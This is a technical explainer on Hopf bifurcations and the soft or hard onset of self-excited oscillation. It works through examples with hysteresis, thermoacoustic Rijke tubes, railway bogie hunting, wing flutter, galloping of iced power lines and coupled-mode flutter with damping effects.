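The control parameter a is the prey level at which predators eat at half their maximum rate. The values b = 27/4, c = 2 and d = 1 keep the numbers simple. Multiplying both equations by a + u changes how fast the populations move along their path but not the path itself, and removes the fractions:

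u′ = (27/4) u(a + u)(1 − u) − 2uv

v′ = −a v + u v

The populations are in balance at u = a and v = (27/4)a(1 − a). The growth rate of small disturbances, in the new time, is

m = (27/8) a(1 − 3a)

It crosses zero at a = 1/3 with nonzero speed, since its slope there is −27/8. It is negative for larger a and positive for smaller a, so the equilibrium loses stability as a falls through 1/3.

At that value, the balance is at u = 1/3 and v = 3/2. Writing u = 1/3 + x and v = (3/2)(1 + y) gives

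x′ = −y − (9/4)x² − 3xy − (27/4)x³

y′ = x + xy

so ω is 1. The derivatives that matter are F_xx = −9/2, F_xy = −3 and F_xxx = −81/2. G_xy is 1, but it drops out because G_xx and G_yy are both zero. The formula becomes

16 l = −81/2 + (−3)(−9/2) = −27

and l is −27/16, or about −1.69. The onset is soft, although the second-order terms push the other way and cancel a third of the cubic contribution. Kuznetsov finds a negative l for all values of b, c and d at which the bifurcation occurs, and Shi finds the same sign with the model in different units.

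Dividing the growth rate by |l| gives the size of the new cycle. Near the critical value, the prey population swings about √(2(1/3 − a)) to either side of its equilibrium. The swing is about 0.045 when a is 0.001 below 1/3, and 0.089 when a is 0.004 below.

Second-order terms alone can also decide the outcome. An example from Bautin, which Kuznetsov sets as an exercise, is x′ = y and y′ = −x + p y + x² + xy + y². It has no cubic terms, yet the formula gives l = 1/4, so the onset is hard.

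### What a small push can measure

A common stability test is to disturb a system slightly and time its return to rest. This measures m, because the ratio of the cubic term to the linear term, |l| r²/|m|, becomes negligible as the disturbance shrinks.

For example, two systems might both have m = −0.01, with l = −1 in the first and l = 1 in the second. A disturbance of 0.01 decays at a rate of 0.0101 in the first and 0.0099 in the second, a difference that measurement noise could easily hide. A disturbance of 0.2 dies out in the first but grows in the second, because it starts outside the unstable cycle at r = 0.1. An engineer who repeated the small test closer to the critical value would see the decay slow down in both systems, and could predict the critical value quite accurately without learning which kind of onset to expect.

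In principle, small disturbances reveal the sign of l exactly at the critical value, where the linear term is zero. Kuznetsov notes that the stability of the equilibrium there determines the type of bifurcation. But with ω = 1, a disturbance of 0.01 would take about 600 cycles to double if l were 1, and about 2,400 to halve if l were −1, and m would have to stay much closer to zero than 0.0001 throughout. It is more practical to compute l from the equations, if they are known, or to disturb the system to an amplitude comparable to √(|m/l|), where the cubic term matters.

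## When does oscillation start gently, and when does it start with a jump?

In a hard onset, the first Lyapunov coefficient l is positive, so an oscillation strengthens its own growth as it gets larger. The polar form r′ = m r + l r³ then has no steady oscillation past the critical value, and the amplitude becomes infinite in a finite time. Real systems have some further effect that limits the motion. The simplest equation that includes one is

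r′ = m r + r³ − r⁵

Here r is again the amplitude and m the growth rate of small disturbances, so the critical value is m = 0. The fifth-order term is essential because an analysis that stops at third order can't detect the large steady oscillation in a system of this kind, as Wei and Yabuno (2019) point out in *Subcritical Hopf and saddle-node bifurcations in hunting motion*.

### Two oscillations at the same parameter value

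Dividing the equation by r gives the growth rate of an oscillation of amplitude r:

m + r² − r⁴

The growth rate is m for tiny oscillations. It rises with amplitude r to a maximum of m + 0.25 at r = 0.71, and then falls. If m is below −0.25, the rate is negative at every amplitude, so every oscillation dies out. A steady oscillation first becomes possible at m = −0.25, and its amplitude is already large, at 0.71.

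Between m = −0.25 and m = 0, the growth rate is zero at two amplitudes, given by

r² = (1 ± √(1 + 4m)) / 2

At m = −0.1, the system has an unstable limit cycle with amplitude 0.34 and a stable one with amplitude 0.94. A disturbance of 0.33 dies out, while one of 0.35 grows to 0.94. The system therefore returns to rest only if the disturbance is smaller than the amplitude of the unstable cycle.

The table compares this system with the soft system r′ = m r − r³, which has the same critical value and responds to tiny disturbances in the same way.

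| m | Hard system: kick needed to start oscillation | Hard system: large oscillation | Soft system: oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | No kick is enough | None | None |
| −0.25 | 0.71 | 0.71 | None |
| −0.2 | 0.53 | 0.85 | None |
| −0.1 | 0.34 | 0.94 | None |
| −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.99 | None |
| 0 | Any | 1.00 | None |
| 0.01 | Any | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | Any | 1.04 | 0.32 |

At m = −0.01, a kick of 0.11 sends the hard system into an oscillation nine times as large as the kick, while the soft system returns to rest after a kick of any size. So a system can be stable in the ordinary engineering sense and still be unsafe. The largest kick from which the hard system can recover also shrinks quickly near the critical value.

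### Hysteresis

Suppose an engineer slowly raises m from −0.3. Nothing visible happens at −0.25, because the system is at rest and that state is still stable. At m = 0 the state of rest becomes unstable, and the amplitude jumps to 1. The jump takes time. At m = 0.01, a disturbance of 0.01 takes about 196 units of time to reach 0.1, but only another 36 to reach 0.9. In the soft system, the same disturbance levels off at 0.1.

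If the engineer lowers m, the large oscillation continues below m = 0. Its amplitude shrinks only from 1 to 0.71 before the oscillation collapses at m = −0.25. This difference between the starting and stopping values of m is called hysteresis, and iced power lines can show it too. Because of hysteresis, turning a machine down to a setting at which it was quiet a minute earlier may not stop the vibration. A soft system has no hysteresis, so its amplitude follows the same curve whether m rises or falls.

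Experimenters have to change the parameter slowly to distinguish properly between a gentle start and a jump. Berglund (1999) notes in *Dynamic bifurcations* that sweeping the parameter continuously delays the departure from rest, so even a system that starts gently can appear to jump.

Persistent disturbances narrow the hysteresis. Wei and Yabuno attribute this to disturbances that can carry the amplitude across the unstable cycle in either direction, so the oscillation starts earlier as the parameter rises and stops earlier as it falls. If disturbances in the worked example can change the amplitude by up to 0.2, the system can jump up once m reaches −0.038 and collapse once m falls to −0.230. Wei and Yabuno suggest using the measured width of the hysteresis to estimate the strength of the disturbances.

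### Sound in a heated tube

A Rijke tube is an open-ended pipe with a hot wire grid inside. It can produce a loud, steady tone, and engineers use it as a simple model of pressure oscillations in rocket engines and gas turbines. Sound in the tube moves air back and forth through the grid, which changes how fast the air picks up heat. Rayleigh explained that heat added to the air during compression strengthens the sound, while heat added during expansion weakens it.

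Sreelatha, Radhakrishnan and Sujith (2026), in *Shock-induced tipping in a thermoacoustic system*, used a horizontal tube one metre long, with a steady flow of air from a compressor and an electrically heated grid. They changed the voltage across the grid in steps and waited four minutes at each value. In ten runs, the tone started at 2.26 volts as they raised the voltage and stopped at 2.08 volts as they lowered it, with a variation of 0.04 volts in each figure.

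They then tested 2.16 volts, which lies between the two thresholds. When they approached it at 3 millivolts per second, the tube stayed quiet. When they raised the voltage to 0.5 volts at the same rate and then switched to 2.16 volts within 0.3 milliseconds, the pressure fluctuations grew from 4 to 300 pascals. Each procedure gave the same result in all ten trials. The final voltage was below the starting threshold in both cases, so the jump can't have happened because the resting state became unstable. Random noise can't easily explain it either, since the same noise was present in the quiet runs. According to the experimenters' model, the sudden heating pushes the system beyond the range from which it returns to rest. A rapid change in the control parameter can therefore start the oscillation even if the parameter never reaches its critical value.

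Manoj, Pawar and colleagues (2022), in *Rijke tube*, review a model that helps explain why a larger sound can gain energy more easily. The fluctuation in heat release is proportional to

√|1/3 + u| − √(1/3)

where u is the fluctuation in air speed at the grid a moment earlier, as a fraction of the mean speed. The delay plays a similar part to the one in Airy's theory of the voice. If u swings by a third of the mean speed, the heat fluctuation at the frequency of the tone is 20 percent larger than simple proportion would give. If u swings by the whole mean speed, it is less than a third of the proportional value. The energy supply thus becomes more effective as the sound grows and then much less effective, which is the pattern that r² − r⁴ represents in the worked example.

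The same apparatus can start oscillating gently or with a jump. Manoj and colleagues report that at low air flow, the sound grows continuously as the heating power increases and follows nearly the same curve as the power decreases. At high air flow, the sound starts with a jump and shows hysteresis.

The large oscillation can seriously damage an engine, as pressure oscillations did during development of the F-1 engine for the Saturn V rocket. Engineers call this condition "combustion instability", although the oscillation is a stable limit cycle.

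### Hunting in railway vehicles

Railway wheels are slightly tapered and fixed in pairs to an axle, forming a wheelset. When a wheelset moves to one side, the wheel on that side rolls on a larger radius and steers the pair back toward the middle of the track. At high speed, the wheelset overshoots farther each time and begins to weave from side to side, which engineers call hunting. The vehicle's forward motion supplies the energy.

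In *Real-time multibody modeling and simulation of a scaled bogie test rig* (2020), Shrestha, Spiryagin and Wu compared a simulation with a quarter-scale bogie (the frame that holds a vehicle's wheelsets) running on rollers. At 35 km/h, the bogie settled with or without a sideways push. At 54.6 km/h, it hunted after a push of 427 newtons lasting a tenth of a second. At 67 km/h, with no push, it began to hunt after 5.5 seconds. The state of rest therefore loses stability somewhere between 54.6 and 67 km/h.

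The evidence for the stopping speed comes only from the simulation. When the simulated bogie slowed from 67 km/h while hunting, the hunting stopped at about 35 km/h, which corresponds to 140 km/h for a full-size vehicle. The true lower threshold may be somewhat higher, because the speed fell by 3 km/h every second and an oscillation takes time to die out. Wei and Yabuno observed hysteresis in a real wheelset on rollers.

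These thresholds change during a vehicle's life. *Influence factors on critical speed hysteresis in railway vehicles*, a 2003 analysis of passenger cars, concludes that accurate predictions of the hysteresis must include wheel wear and suspension deterioration. *Acceleration data-based robust on-board monitoring of hunting proximity in railway vehicles* (2026) notes that the hunting speed is generally unknown in service and proposes using vibration measurements to estimate how far a vehicle's current speed is from it.

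### Wings below their flutter speed

Flutter is self-excited vibration of a wing in an air stream. Engineers usually calculate the critical flutter speed by assuming infinitesimally small disturbances, but *Aeroelastic response of an airfoil to gusts* (2020) points out that a gust can start a large oscillation below that speed.

Lee, Barton and Renson (2022), in *Modelling of physical systems with a Hopf bifurcation using mechanistic models*, measured both the large oscillation and the smaller, unstable one. Their wind-tunnel wing was mounted on springs that let it move up and down and pitch (rotate nose-up and nose-down). An unstable cycle normally disappears as soon as anything disturbs it, so they used a shaker to hold the wing near it. Lee, Barton and Renson (2020), in *Reduced-order modelling of flutter oscillations using normal forms and scientific machine learning*, had described how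 to adjust the target motion until the shaker needs almost no force, so that the remaining motion is very close to one the wing could perform by itself.

The wing had both kinds of cycle at 14.9, 15.6 and 16.5 metres per second. To estimate the thresholds, the researchers fitted an equation of the form

r′ = (U − U₀) r + a r³ − r⁵

where U is the wind speed, U₀ its critical value and a the strength of the cubic term. Rest and a large oscillation are both stable over a range of a²/4 below U₀. The fit put the loss of stability at 17.67 metres per second and the end of the oscillation at 14.66. After rescaling, this is the worked example with m ≈ (U − 17.67)/12, so a wind of 16.5 metres per second corresponds to m ≈ −0.1. The amplitudes don't carry over so directly, because the fitted model uses a neural network to convert r into the wing's actual motion.

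The researchers estimated both thresholds from only seven measured oscillations, and leaving out one of the stable ones noticeably shifted the lower threshold. The evidence that a stable and an unstable cycle coexist is stronger, because the researchers measured both directly at three wind speeds.

Another set of experiments shows how the energy supply creates the jump. In *Flow-induced oscillations of pitching swept wings*, Zhu and Breuer (2023) placed wings in a water tunnel, with a motor that imitated a spring of adjustable stiffness. As they softened the spring at a constant water speed, the wing suddenly began to swing through large angles. When they stiffened it again, the swinging continued past the stiffness at which it had started. They also forced the wing to swing at many chosen amplitudes and frequencies, and measured the power it received from the water minus the power it lost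 to damping. The freely swinging wing settled at amplitudes where the two balanced in the forced tests.

Before this oscillation began, the wing had already tilted to a small steady angle, so the onset was not a simple loss of stability at rest. Once the angle exceeded 12 degrees, the flow stalled, the turning force from the water dropped, and the spring swung the wing back the other way. Zhu and Breuer could predict the threshold from measurements on a stationary wing. They describe the onset as a subcritical Hopf bifurcation, but a jump with hysteresis doesn't by itself prove that the real parts of a pair of eigenvalues became positive.

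### Turning a hard onset into a soft one

A designer can move the critical value, change the kind of onset, or do both. Ordinary damping lowers m. In the worked example, lowering m from 0.01 to −0.1 makes rest stable, but a kick above 0.34 still starts a large oscillation. To prevent that, the designer has to bring m below −0.25.

Another possibility is a force that is negligible for small motions but removes more and more energy as they grow. If its strength is K, the equation becomes

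r′ = m r + (1 − K) r³ − r⁵

The critical value stays at m = 0. With K = 0.5, the amplitude jumps there to 0.71 instead of 1, and the hysteresis extends only to m = −0.0625 instead of −0.25. With K = 2, the onset is soft, and the amplitude at m = 0.01 is 0.10 instead of 1.00. Berglund notes that engineers have designed feedback controls that make onsets soft to limit the oscillation.

A change in the structure can have the same effect. In *Hunting Stability Test of Railway Bogies on Roller Rigs and Bifurcation*, Yamanaga and Kido (2017) tested two bogies that differed mainly in wheel profile. One began to hunt with a small amplitude and the other with a large one, which they identified as soft and hard onsets. They also found that wheel-rail contact was much more nonlinear in one bogie than in the other. Zhu and Breuer cite earlier work on pitching wings in which low inertia gave a soft onset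 and high inertia a hard one.

Large oscillations can sometimes occur even without a jump at the critical value. *Isolated large amplitude periodic motions of towed rigid wheels* (2007) analyses shimmy, the side-to-side shaking of a towed wheel. More damping can make shimmy start gently instead of with a jump. But for some parameter values, steady rolling is stable against small disturbances at every towing speed, and a large enough disturbance can still make the wheel shake violently.

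The worked example shows how this is possible. Suppose m depends on some speed setting p as m = −0.1 − p². The state of rest is stable for every p, so a linear analysis finds no critical value. But a large oscillation also exists whenever p is between −0.39 and 0.39, because m is then above −0.25. An engineer who slowly raised p through this range would never see the oscillation, although a kick above 0.34 at p = 0 would start it.

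Dry friction can also mean that an oscillation needs a kick to start. A constant friction force F removes 4FA of energy per cycle at amplitude A, while negative damping adds an amount proportional to A². At small enough amplitudes, friction therefore removes more energy than negative damping adds, however strong the negative damping is. The state of rest then survives small disturbances even beyond the critical value calculated without friction. *Computational study of airfoil stall flutter Limit Cycle Oscillations* (2025) describes a wind-tunnel wing in which friction in the springs made the damping strongly nonlinear at small pitch angles. Hopf's theorem doesn't cover systems with dry friction, because the friction force changes abruptly when the motion reverses.

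A soft onset can also be dangerous. If K = 1, the cubic term vanishes and the amplitude is close to the fourth root of m. The amplitude grows without a jump, but it reaches 0.1 at m = 0.0001. At m = 0.01 it is 0.32, about three times its value with K = 2. Even the ordinary square-root law can produce a dangerous rise. If the hypothetical mast follows that law and sways by one metre in a wind of 11 metres per second, it sways by 32 centimetres at 10.1 metres per second. The sway stops if the wind falls below 10 metres per second, but it may have damaged the mast by then.

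## Why do iced power lines gallop?

After freezing rain, a power line can start to swing up and down by several metres in a steady wind, a motion engineers call galloping. In *Transmission Line Vibration Due to Sleet*, Den Hartog (1932) reported amplitudes of up to 20 feet (about 6 metres) in heavy crosswinds at temperatures just below freezing. Galloping can damage towers and bring two lines so close together that current jumps between them.

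Den Hartog explained galloping in terms of the iced wire's drag and the rate at which its lift changes with the angle of the wind. An engineer can measure both in a wind tunnel while the wire is held still.

### How motion tilts the wind

Drag is the force of the wind along its own direction, and lift is the force at right angles to it. For one metre of line in a horizontal wind of speed U, they are

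D = ½ ρ U² d C_D

L = ½ ρ U² d C_L

where ρ is the density of the air, d is the width of the wire, and the coefficients C_D and C_L depend on the wire's shape and on the angle at which it meets the wind.

Suppose the wire is moving downward at speed v. Relative to the wire, the air is then also moving upward at speed v, so the apparent wind comes from slightly below. For small v, the angle of the tilt in radians is

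α = v/U

A wire falling at 0.5 metres per second in a wind of 10 metres per second meets the air at an angle of 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees.

The tilt has two effects on the vertical force. Drag acts along the apparent wind, so it now has a small upward part, Dα. The lift also changes, by ½ρU²d C_L′ α, where C_L′ is the slope of the lift coefficient against the angle. The apparent wind is slightly faster than the true wind, but this difference is proportional to v² and is negligible for small motions. Adding the two effects and replacing α with v/U gives

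extra upward force = ½ ρ U d (C_L′ + C_D) v

The force is proportional to the wire's velocity. If the sum in brackets is positive, the air pushes up while the wire moves down, which damps the motion. If the sum is negative, the air pushes down while the wire moves down, and up while it moves up. This is negative damping, and Den Hartog's criterion for it is

C_L′ + C_D < 0

The derivation treats the moving wire as if it were stationary in a wind of the same apparent speed and direction. Engineers call this the quasi-steady assumption.

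### Why a round wire is safe

The drag coefficient is always positive, so drag on its own damps vertical motion. Galloping requires the lift to fall as the apparent wind tilts upward, and to fall steeply enough to outweigh the drag.

A round wire is symmetric, so it has no lift. Thompson and Sieber (2014), in *Nonlinear Dynamic Interactions between flow-induced Galloping and Shell-like Buckling*, note that the only force the wind exerts on it is drag along the apparent wind, which opposes any motion of the wire. There are a few exceptions. A rivulet of rainwater can make a round cable asymmetric, and researchers have also studied galloping in dry round cables inclined to the wind, where the force coefficients can change with wind speed.

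Ice usually builds up on one side of a wire and gives it lift that varies with the angle of the wind. If the lift rises with the angle, as it does at first on an ordinary wing, it adds damping. The danger comes from ice shapes that make the air flow separate from the surface.

The standard example is a square bar, where the flow separates at the two front corners. When the wind comes from slightly below, the separated flow passes closer to the lower face and creates stronger suction there, which pulls the bar down. Konishi, Shiraishi and Matsumoto measured this negative lift on a bar 20 centimetres wide in *On Galloping Oscillation of Square Prism in Two Dimensional Uniform Flow*. The trend in lift changed abruptly at a wind angle of about 13 degrees, which they attribute to the flow reattaching to the side of the bar.

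Their measurements also show how sensitive the criterion can be to small errors. The drag coefficient was about 1.5, and the fitted sum of the lift slope and drag coefficient was −0.5, which implies a lift slope of about −2.0 per radian. A 10 percent error in the slope would change the sum by 40 percent.

### The critical wind speed

A real line also has structural damping, for instance from friction between its strands. Let M be the mass of one metre of line, ζ its damping ratio and ω its natural frequency in radians per second. The damping coefficient is then 2Mζω. Galloping begins when the negative damping from the air exceeds it, at a wind speed of

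U = 4 M ζ ω / (ρ d |C_L′ + C_D|)

For a line with a mass of 1.5 kilograms per metre, a damping ratio of 0.01 and a frequency of 3.14 radians per second (one swing every two seconds), the numerator is 0.188. With an air density of 1.25 kilograms per cubic metre, a width of 0.03 metres and a sum of −0.5, the denominator is 0.0188. The critical wind speed is therefore about 10 metres per second.

The critical speed is proportional to the damping ratio, so halving the damping lowers it to 5 metres per second. The shape of the ice matters at least as much. With a sum of −0.1, the same line would need a wind of 50 metres per second to gallop. With no ice and a drag coefficient of 1, it would have about three times its still-air damping in a wind of 10 metres per second.

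Just above the critical speed, galloping develops slowly. In a wind of 12 metres per second, a small swing of this line doubles in just under two minutes. Growing from one centimetre to one metre would take about 13 minutes, or about 5 minutes in a wind of 15 metres per second, so a brief gust would not be enough to produce a swing that large.

### Jumps in the galloping of a square bar

Den Hartog's criterion gives the onset but not the size of the motion. G. V. Parkinson and J. D. Smith calculated the size for a square bar in a well-known 1964 paper, using the force on a stationary bar over a wide range of angles. Konishi and colleagues reproduce the force curve that Parkinson reported. In the direction of the bar's motion, the force coefficient is

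2.69 s − 168 s³ + 6270 s⁵ − 59,900 s⁷

where s is the bar's speed divided by the wind speed, which is also the tilt of the apparent wind. The first coefficient, 2.69, is the size of Den Hartog's negative sum.

As with van der Pol's equation, the steady amplitude follows from balancing the energy gained and lost over one cycle. If s now stands for the largest tilt during the cycle and U₀ for the critical wind speed, the balance is

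2.69 U₀/U = 2.69 − 126 s² + 3919 s⁴ − 32,758 s⁶

The right-hand side measures how effectively the wind supplies energy to an oscillation of a given size. As the oscillation grows, this value falls at first, so the onset is soft. It then rises between 8.6 and 13.7 degrees of tilt before falling again. The rise produces a jump and hysteresis well above the critical speed.

The table gives the resulting amplitudes for a bar that swings once every two seconds and has a critical wind speed of 10 metres per second.

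| Wind speed (m/s) | Amplitude as the wind rises (m) | Amplitude as the wind falls (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 12 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 15 | 0.48 | 1.27 |
| 18 | 0.78 | 1.57 |
| 20 | 1.76 | 1.76 |

When the wind rises to 18.4 metres per second, the bar's amplitude jumps from 0.87 to 1.60 metres. When the wind falls again, the amplitude drops from 0.94 to 0.27 metres at 12.4 metres per second. Between these wind speeds, the bar can gallop steadily at either of two amplitudes.

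The balance also implies that s depends only on the ratio U/U₀. Rescaling wind speed and amplitude by the damping should therefore put bars with different damping on a single curve. Smith (1962), in *An experimental study of the aeroelastic instability of rectangular cylinders*, tested this in a wind tunnel. Air bearings let the bars move only across the wind, and an electromagnetic device added a precisely known amount of damping. The results for the square bar agreed with the quasi-steady theory, and the curves for different damping collapsed onto one. Longer rectangles didn't fit the theory, and those more than four times as deep as they were wide didn't gallop.

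Konishi and colleagues obtained a different force curve for small angles. Its first coefficient is 0.5 instead of 2.69, and its cubic term has the opposite sign, which makes the onset hard. For a bar with a critical wind speed of 10 metres per second on Parkinson's curve, the critical speed on Konishi's curve is 54. But the large oscillation persists down to nearly the same speed on both curves, 12.4 metres per second on Parkinson's and 11.6 on Konishi's. On Konishi's curve, a strong enough push could therefore start violent galloping far below the critical wind speed. Konishi and colleagues suggest that the curves differ because their bar was four times as wide as Parkinson's and they tested it at a higher Reynolds number, a measure of the flow's inertia relative to its viscosity.

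The bar's proportions and the smoothness of the wind can also change the kind of onset. Thompson and Sieber summarize results by the engineer Milos Novak, who applied the same method to several rectangles. A bar twice as deep along the wind as across it jumped to a large oscillation in a smooth wind, but started gently in a slightly turbulent one. With its long side across the wind, the same shape was stable at rest at every wind speed but could still gallop after a large enough push. Novak's theory agreed well with his experiments, so the method can work for some shapes other than a square, even though Smith found a poor fit for longer rectangles.

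The motion of a hanging cable is harder to predict than that of a rigid bar, because the cable's tension changes as it swings. In *Wind Excited Vibration of Square Section Beam and Suspended Cable*, Mukhopadhyay found that theory matched experiment well for the frequency of a suspended square-section cable, but only qualitatively for its amplitude.

### When the quasi-steady assumption holds

The quasi-steady assumption requires air to pass the wire in much less time than the wire takes to complete a cycle. *A benchmark between two different numerical models for ice galloping prediction*, by Zanelli, Bucca and colleagues, puts the minimum reduced velocity at 20 to 30. Reduced velocity is the number of wire widths the wind travels during one cycle, or U/(fd), where U is the wind speed, f is the number of cycles per second and d is the wire's width. For the example line in a wind of 10 metres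 per second, it is about 670, far above the minimum. The wire would shed eddies about 67 times a second, more than a hundred times per swing.

This model is less suitable for short, stiff or lightly damped structures. Konishi and colleagues note that if the calculated galloping speed is lower than the wind speed at which eddies resonate with the structure, the eddies start the vibration, which turns into galloping as the wind rises. *Experimental investigation of the aeroelastic instability of bluff two-dimensional cylinders* (1960) similarly concludes from wind-tunnel tests that forces on a stationary bar are a useful approximation, but that a complete theory has to include both negative damping and resonance with eddies.

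The derivation also assumes that the wire moves at right angles to the wind, but a steady wind pushes a hanging line sideways, so its swing is no longer vertical. Nikitas and Macdonald (2014), in *Misconceptions and generalizations of the Den Hartog galloping criterion*, recalculated the damping for such cases using published force measurements on a range of shapes. For squares and similar rectangles, the correction made little difference. For a D-shaped section at about 40 degrees to the wind, the true negative damping was almost twice as strong as the simple sum suggests, so the actual critical wind speed would be only about half the predicted one. For some iced cables, the simple sum instead overstated the instability.

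### The puzzle of lightly iced lines

The most serious difficulty comes from the lines that gallop most often. *Wind Tunnel Studies on the Galloping of Lightly-Iced Transmission Lines* (Fleming and Popplewell, 2010) cites North American field reports showing that these lines have only a thin layer of ice, at most a tenth of the wire's diameter. They usually gallop in steady winds of about 5 to 15 metres per second, which fits the example above. They can move up to 15 metres vertically from top to bottom, completing one cycle every 2 to 10 seconds. They may also sway sideways by up to 3 metres and twist by up to about 40 degrees.

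Fleming and Popplewell made a full-scale plaster replica of a 28.6-millimetre-thick wire that had been exposed outdoors to artificial freezing rain. They measured the lift and drag every two degrees around the full circle, in winds of 10, 14 and 18 metres per second. Den Hartog's sum was positive at every angle and speed, so the wire should not have galloped vertically.

Earlier studies disagreed on this point. In tests at the Canadian utility Ontario Hydro, lightly iced wires were also stable against purely vertical motion at wind speeds of 8 and 12 metres per second. A study by M. J. Tunstall found that wires with slightly thicker ice could meet the criterion at about 18 metres per second. Fleming and Popplewell think wind speed explains part of the difference. In their own tests, as the wind rose from 10 to 18 metres per second, the lift curve became steeper and the drag coefficient fell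 from about 1.2 to 1.0, both of which bring the sum closer to zero.

The replica reproduces only one of many possible ice shapes. Fleming and Popplewell also estimated the slopes by fitting smooth curves over 30-degree intervals, which could hide a short, steep drop in lift. Still, their result and Ontario Hydro's make it doubtful that vertical motion alone explains most galloping of lightly iced lines.

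Twisting is the main candidate for the missing mechanism. It turns the ice relative to the wind and so changes the lift, which can add energy to the vertical motion if the timing is right. To look for further effects of rotation, Fleming and Popplewell used a motor to twist the replica back and forth in a wind of 10 metres per second. When it twisted by 5 degrees each way, the forces stayed close to those on a stationary wire. At 20 degrees and about three cycles per second, the drag still matched, but the lift differed slightly. The differences were clear only after averaging about 40 cycles, so they are weak evidence for how much energy twisting supplies to a real line.

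Current models allow a line to move in all these ways. In a benchmark published online in November 2025, Zanelli and colleagues compared two of them on a 400-metre span of four parallel wires with triangular ice. One model, from Japan's Central Research Institute of Electric Power Industry, follows the motion moment by moment. The other, from the Politecnico di Milano, mainly balances the energy gained and lost. The largest vertical amplitudes they predicted at midspan differed by at most 11 percent. But both models assume quasi-steady forces, so their agreement helps check the calculations but doesn't test that assumption.

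Better evidence comes from a full-scale test line at Mogami in Japan, where researchers attached artificial ice of a known shape. An earlier version of the Japanese model agreed well with the galloping they observed. On a line in service, the shape of the ice is very hard to see from the ground, and Zanelli and colleagues write that the models still lack validation against data from such lines.

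## How can two stable vibrations combine into an unstable one?

A power line that is stable against purely vertical motion may still gallop if it also twists. Similarly, an aircraft wing that can only bend or only twist usually has positive damping in an air stream, but a wing that can do both may shake violently above a certain air speed. Engineers call this coupled-mode flutter, or classical flutter.

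The air links the two motions unequally. Scanlan (2002), in *Observations on Low-Speed Aeroelasticity*, gives a simple form for the lift L and the twisting moment M on a section of wing or bridge deck:

L = ½ ρ U² B (a₁h′ + a₂α′ + a₃α)

M = ½ ρ U² B² (b₁h′ + b₂α′ + b₃α)

Here h is the section's vertical displacement, α its angle of twist, B its width, U the wind speed and ρ the air density. The other letters are constants that depend on the shape. The lift depends on the angle of twist, as it does on an iced line, but the moment doesn't depend on the height, because a section one metre higher meets the same wind. Bending can still affect twisting through the section's vertical velocity, or because the wing's centre of mass is off the axis it twists about.

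### When two frequencies meet

The simplest example leaves out damping and keeps only forces that depend on position:

x″ = −x − q y

y″ = q x − 4y

The variable x can represent bending and y twisting, in suitable units. The control parameter q is the coupling strength, which grows with wind speed. The two coupling forces are equally strong but have opposite signs, so a positive y pushes x down while a positive x pushes y up.

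Trying solutions of the form e^(λt) gives (λ² + 1)(λ² + 4) + q² = 0, and therefore

λ² = (−5 ± √(9 − 4q²)) / 2

When q is below 1.5, both values of λ² are negative real numbers, so the eigenvalues are purely imaginary and the system can vibrate steadily at either of two frequencies. At q = 1.5, the square root is zero and the frequencies coincide. Above 1.5, λ² is complex, and one pair of eigenvalues has a positive real part.

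| q | Frequencies | Fastest growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 and 2.00 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1.18 and 1.90 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 1.40 and 1.74 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.58 (merged) | 0 |
| 1.6 | 1.59 | 0.18 |
| 2.0 | 1.63 | 0.41 |

At q = 2 the vibration becomes almost five times as large every cycle. The growth rate rises steeply just past the merger at q = 1.5, roughly as the square root of q − 1.5, so a small further increase in wind speed can make the vibration grow violently.

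Neither motion has negative damping of its own. Holding y at zero leaves x″ = −x, and holding x at zero leaves y″ = −4y, both of which describe steady vibrations. Clamping either motion therefore stops the instability, which is a useful way to test for it in real structures.

The opposite signs are essential. If the second equation were y″ = −q x − 4y, the two frequencies would move apart as q increased, reaching 0.83 and 2.07 at q = 1.

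### How the phase lag supplies energy

Suppose x and y vibrate at the same frequency with amplitudes X and Y, and y lags behind x by a phase angle φ. The work done by the two coupling forces over one cycle is

W = 2π q X Y sin φ

Half of this energy goes into each motion. If the coupling had the same sign in both directions, one motion would lose exactly what the other gained, so the pair could exchange energy but not draw any from the air.

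Below q = 1.5, x and y peak together in both possible vibrations, so φ is zero and the air supplies no net energy. The vibrations differ in shape. At q = 1, y is 0.38 times as large as x in the slower one and 2.62 times as large in the faster one. Both ratios approach 1 as q approaches 1.5, so the vibrations become identical in shape as well as in frequency.

At q = 2, the growing vibration has equal amplitudes in x and y, with y lagging x by 41 degrees. A second vibration, in which y leads x by 41 degrees, loses energy to the air and dies out. Almost any disturbance contains some of each, and the growing one soon dominates.

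### Why the undamped merger is a special case

The merger doesn't satisfy the conditions of the Hopf theorem. At the critical value, two pairs of eigenvalues lie on the imaginary axis instead of one, and before that the undamped system never settles back to rest. Kirillov and Verhulst (2009) explain in *Paradoxes of dissipation-induced destabilization or who opened Whitney's umbrella?* that symmetry allows such a merger to occur when only one parameter varies. Without damping, the equations are the same when time runs backward, so every eigenvalue λ has a partner −λ. In a system without this symmetry, one would generally have to adjust three parameters at once to make two imaginary pairs coincide.

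Adding damping forces −d₁x′ and −d₂y′ breaks the symmetry, so that only one pair of eigenvalues crosses the imaginary axis and its vibration grows, while the other pair's vibration still decays. This is an ordinary Hopf bifurcation. Whether it is soft or hard depends on nonlinear forces that this example leaves out.

With equal damping, the result is unsurprising. If both coefficients are 0.1, the critical value rises slightly, from 1.5 to 1.508. But a formula that Kirillov and Verhulst trace to the Dutch mathematician Oene Bottema shows that unequal damping can lower it. For very small damping, the critical value is approximately

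q = 3 √(d₁d₂) / (d₁ + d₂)

The critical value of q depends only on the ratio of the two coefficients. It is 1.5 when they are equal, 1.30 when one is three times the other, and 0.86 when one is ten times the other. If q is proportional to the square of the wind speed, the fall from 1.5 to 0.86 lowers the critical wind speed by about 24 percent. At the ratio of ten, the two frequencies are still well apart when the instability begins, at 1.13 and 1.93, so an engineer who waited for them to merge would miss the onset.

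The energy account explains how damping can do this. At q = 1.2, x and y would be in step in the slower vibration if there were no damping. With d₁ = 0.01 and d₂ = 0.1, the heavier damping on y makes it lag behind x by 3.6 degrees. When x has an amplitude of 1, this lag lets the coupling supply about 0.24 units of energy per cycle, while damping removes only 0.14, so the vibration grows. Equal damping creates no lag, and the vibration dies out.

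Making both coefficients ten times smaller also makes the lag, the energy gain and the energy loss about ten times smaller. The gain is still larger than the loss, so the system remains unstable, but the amplitude takes about 140 cycles to double instead of about 14. The critical value therefore jumps from 0.86 to 1.5 when damping disappears entirely, although an observer watching for a fixed time would notice no sudden change.

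### Ziegler's column and later analyses

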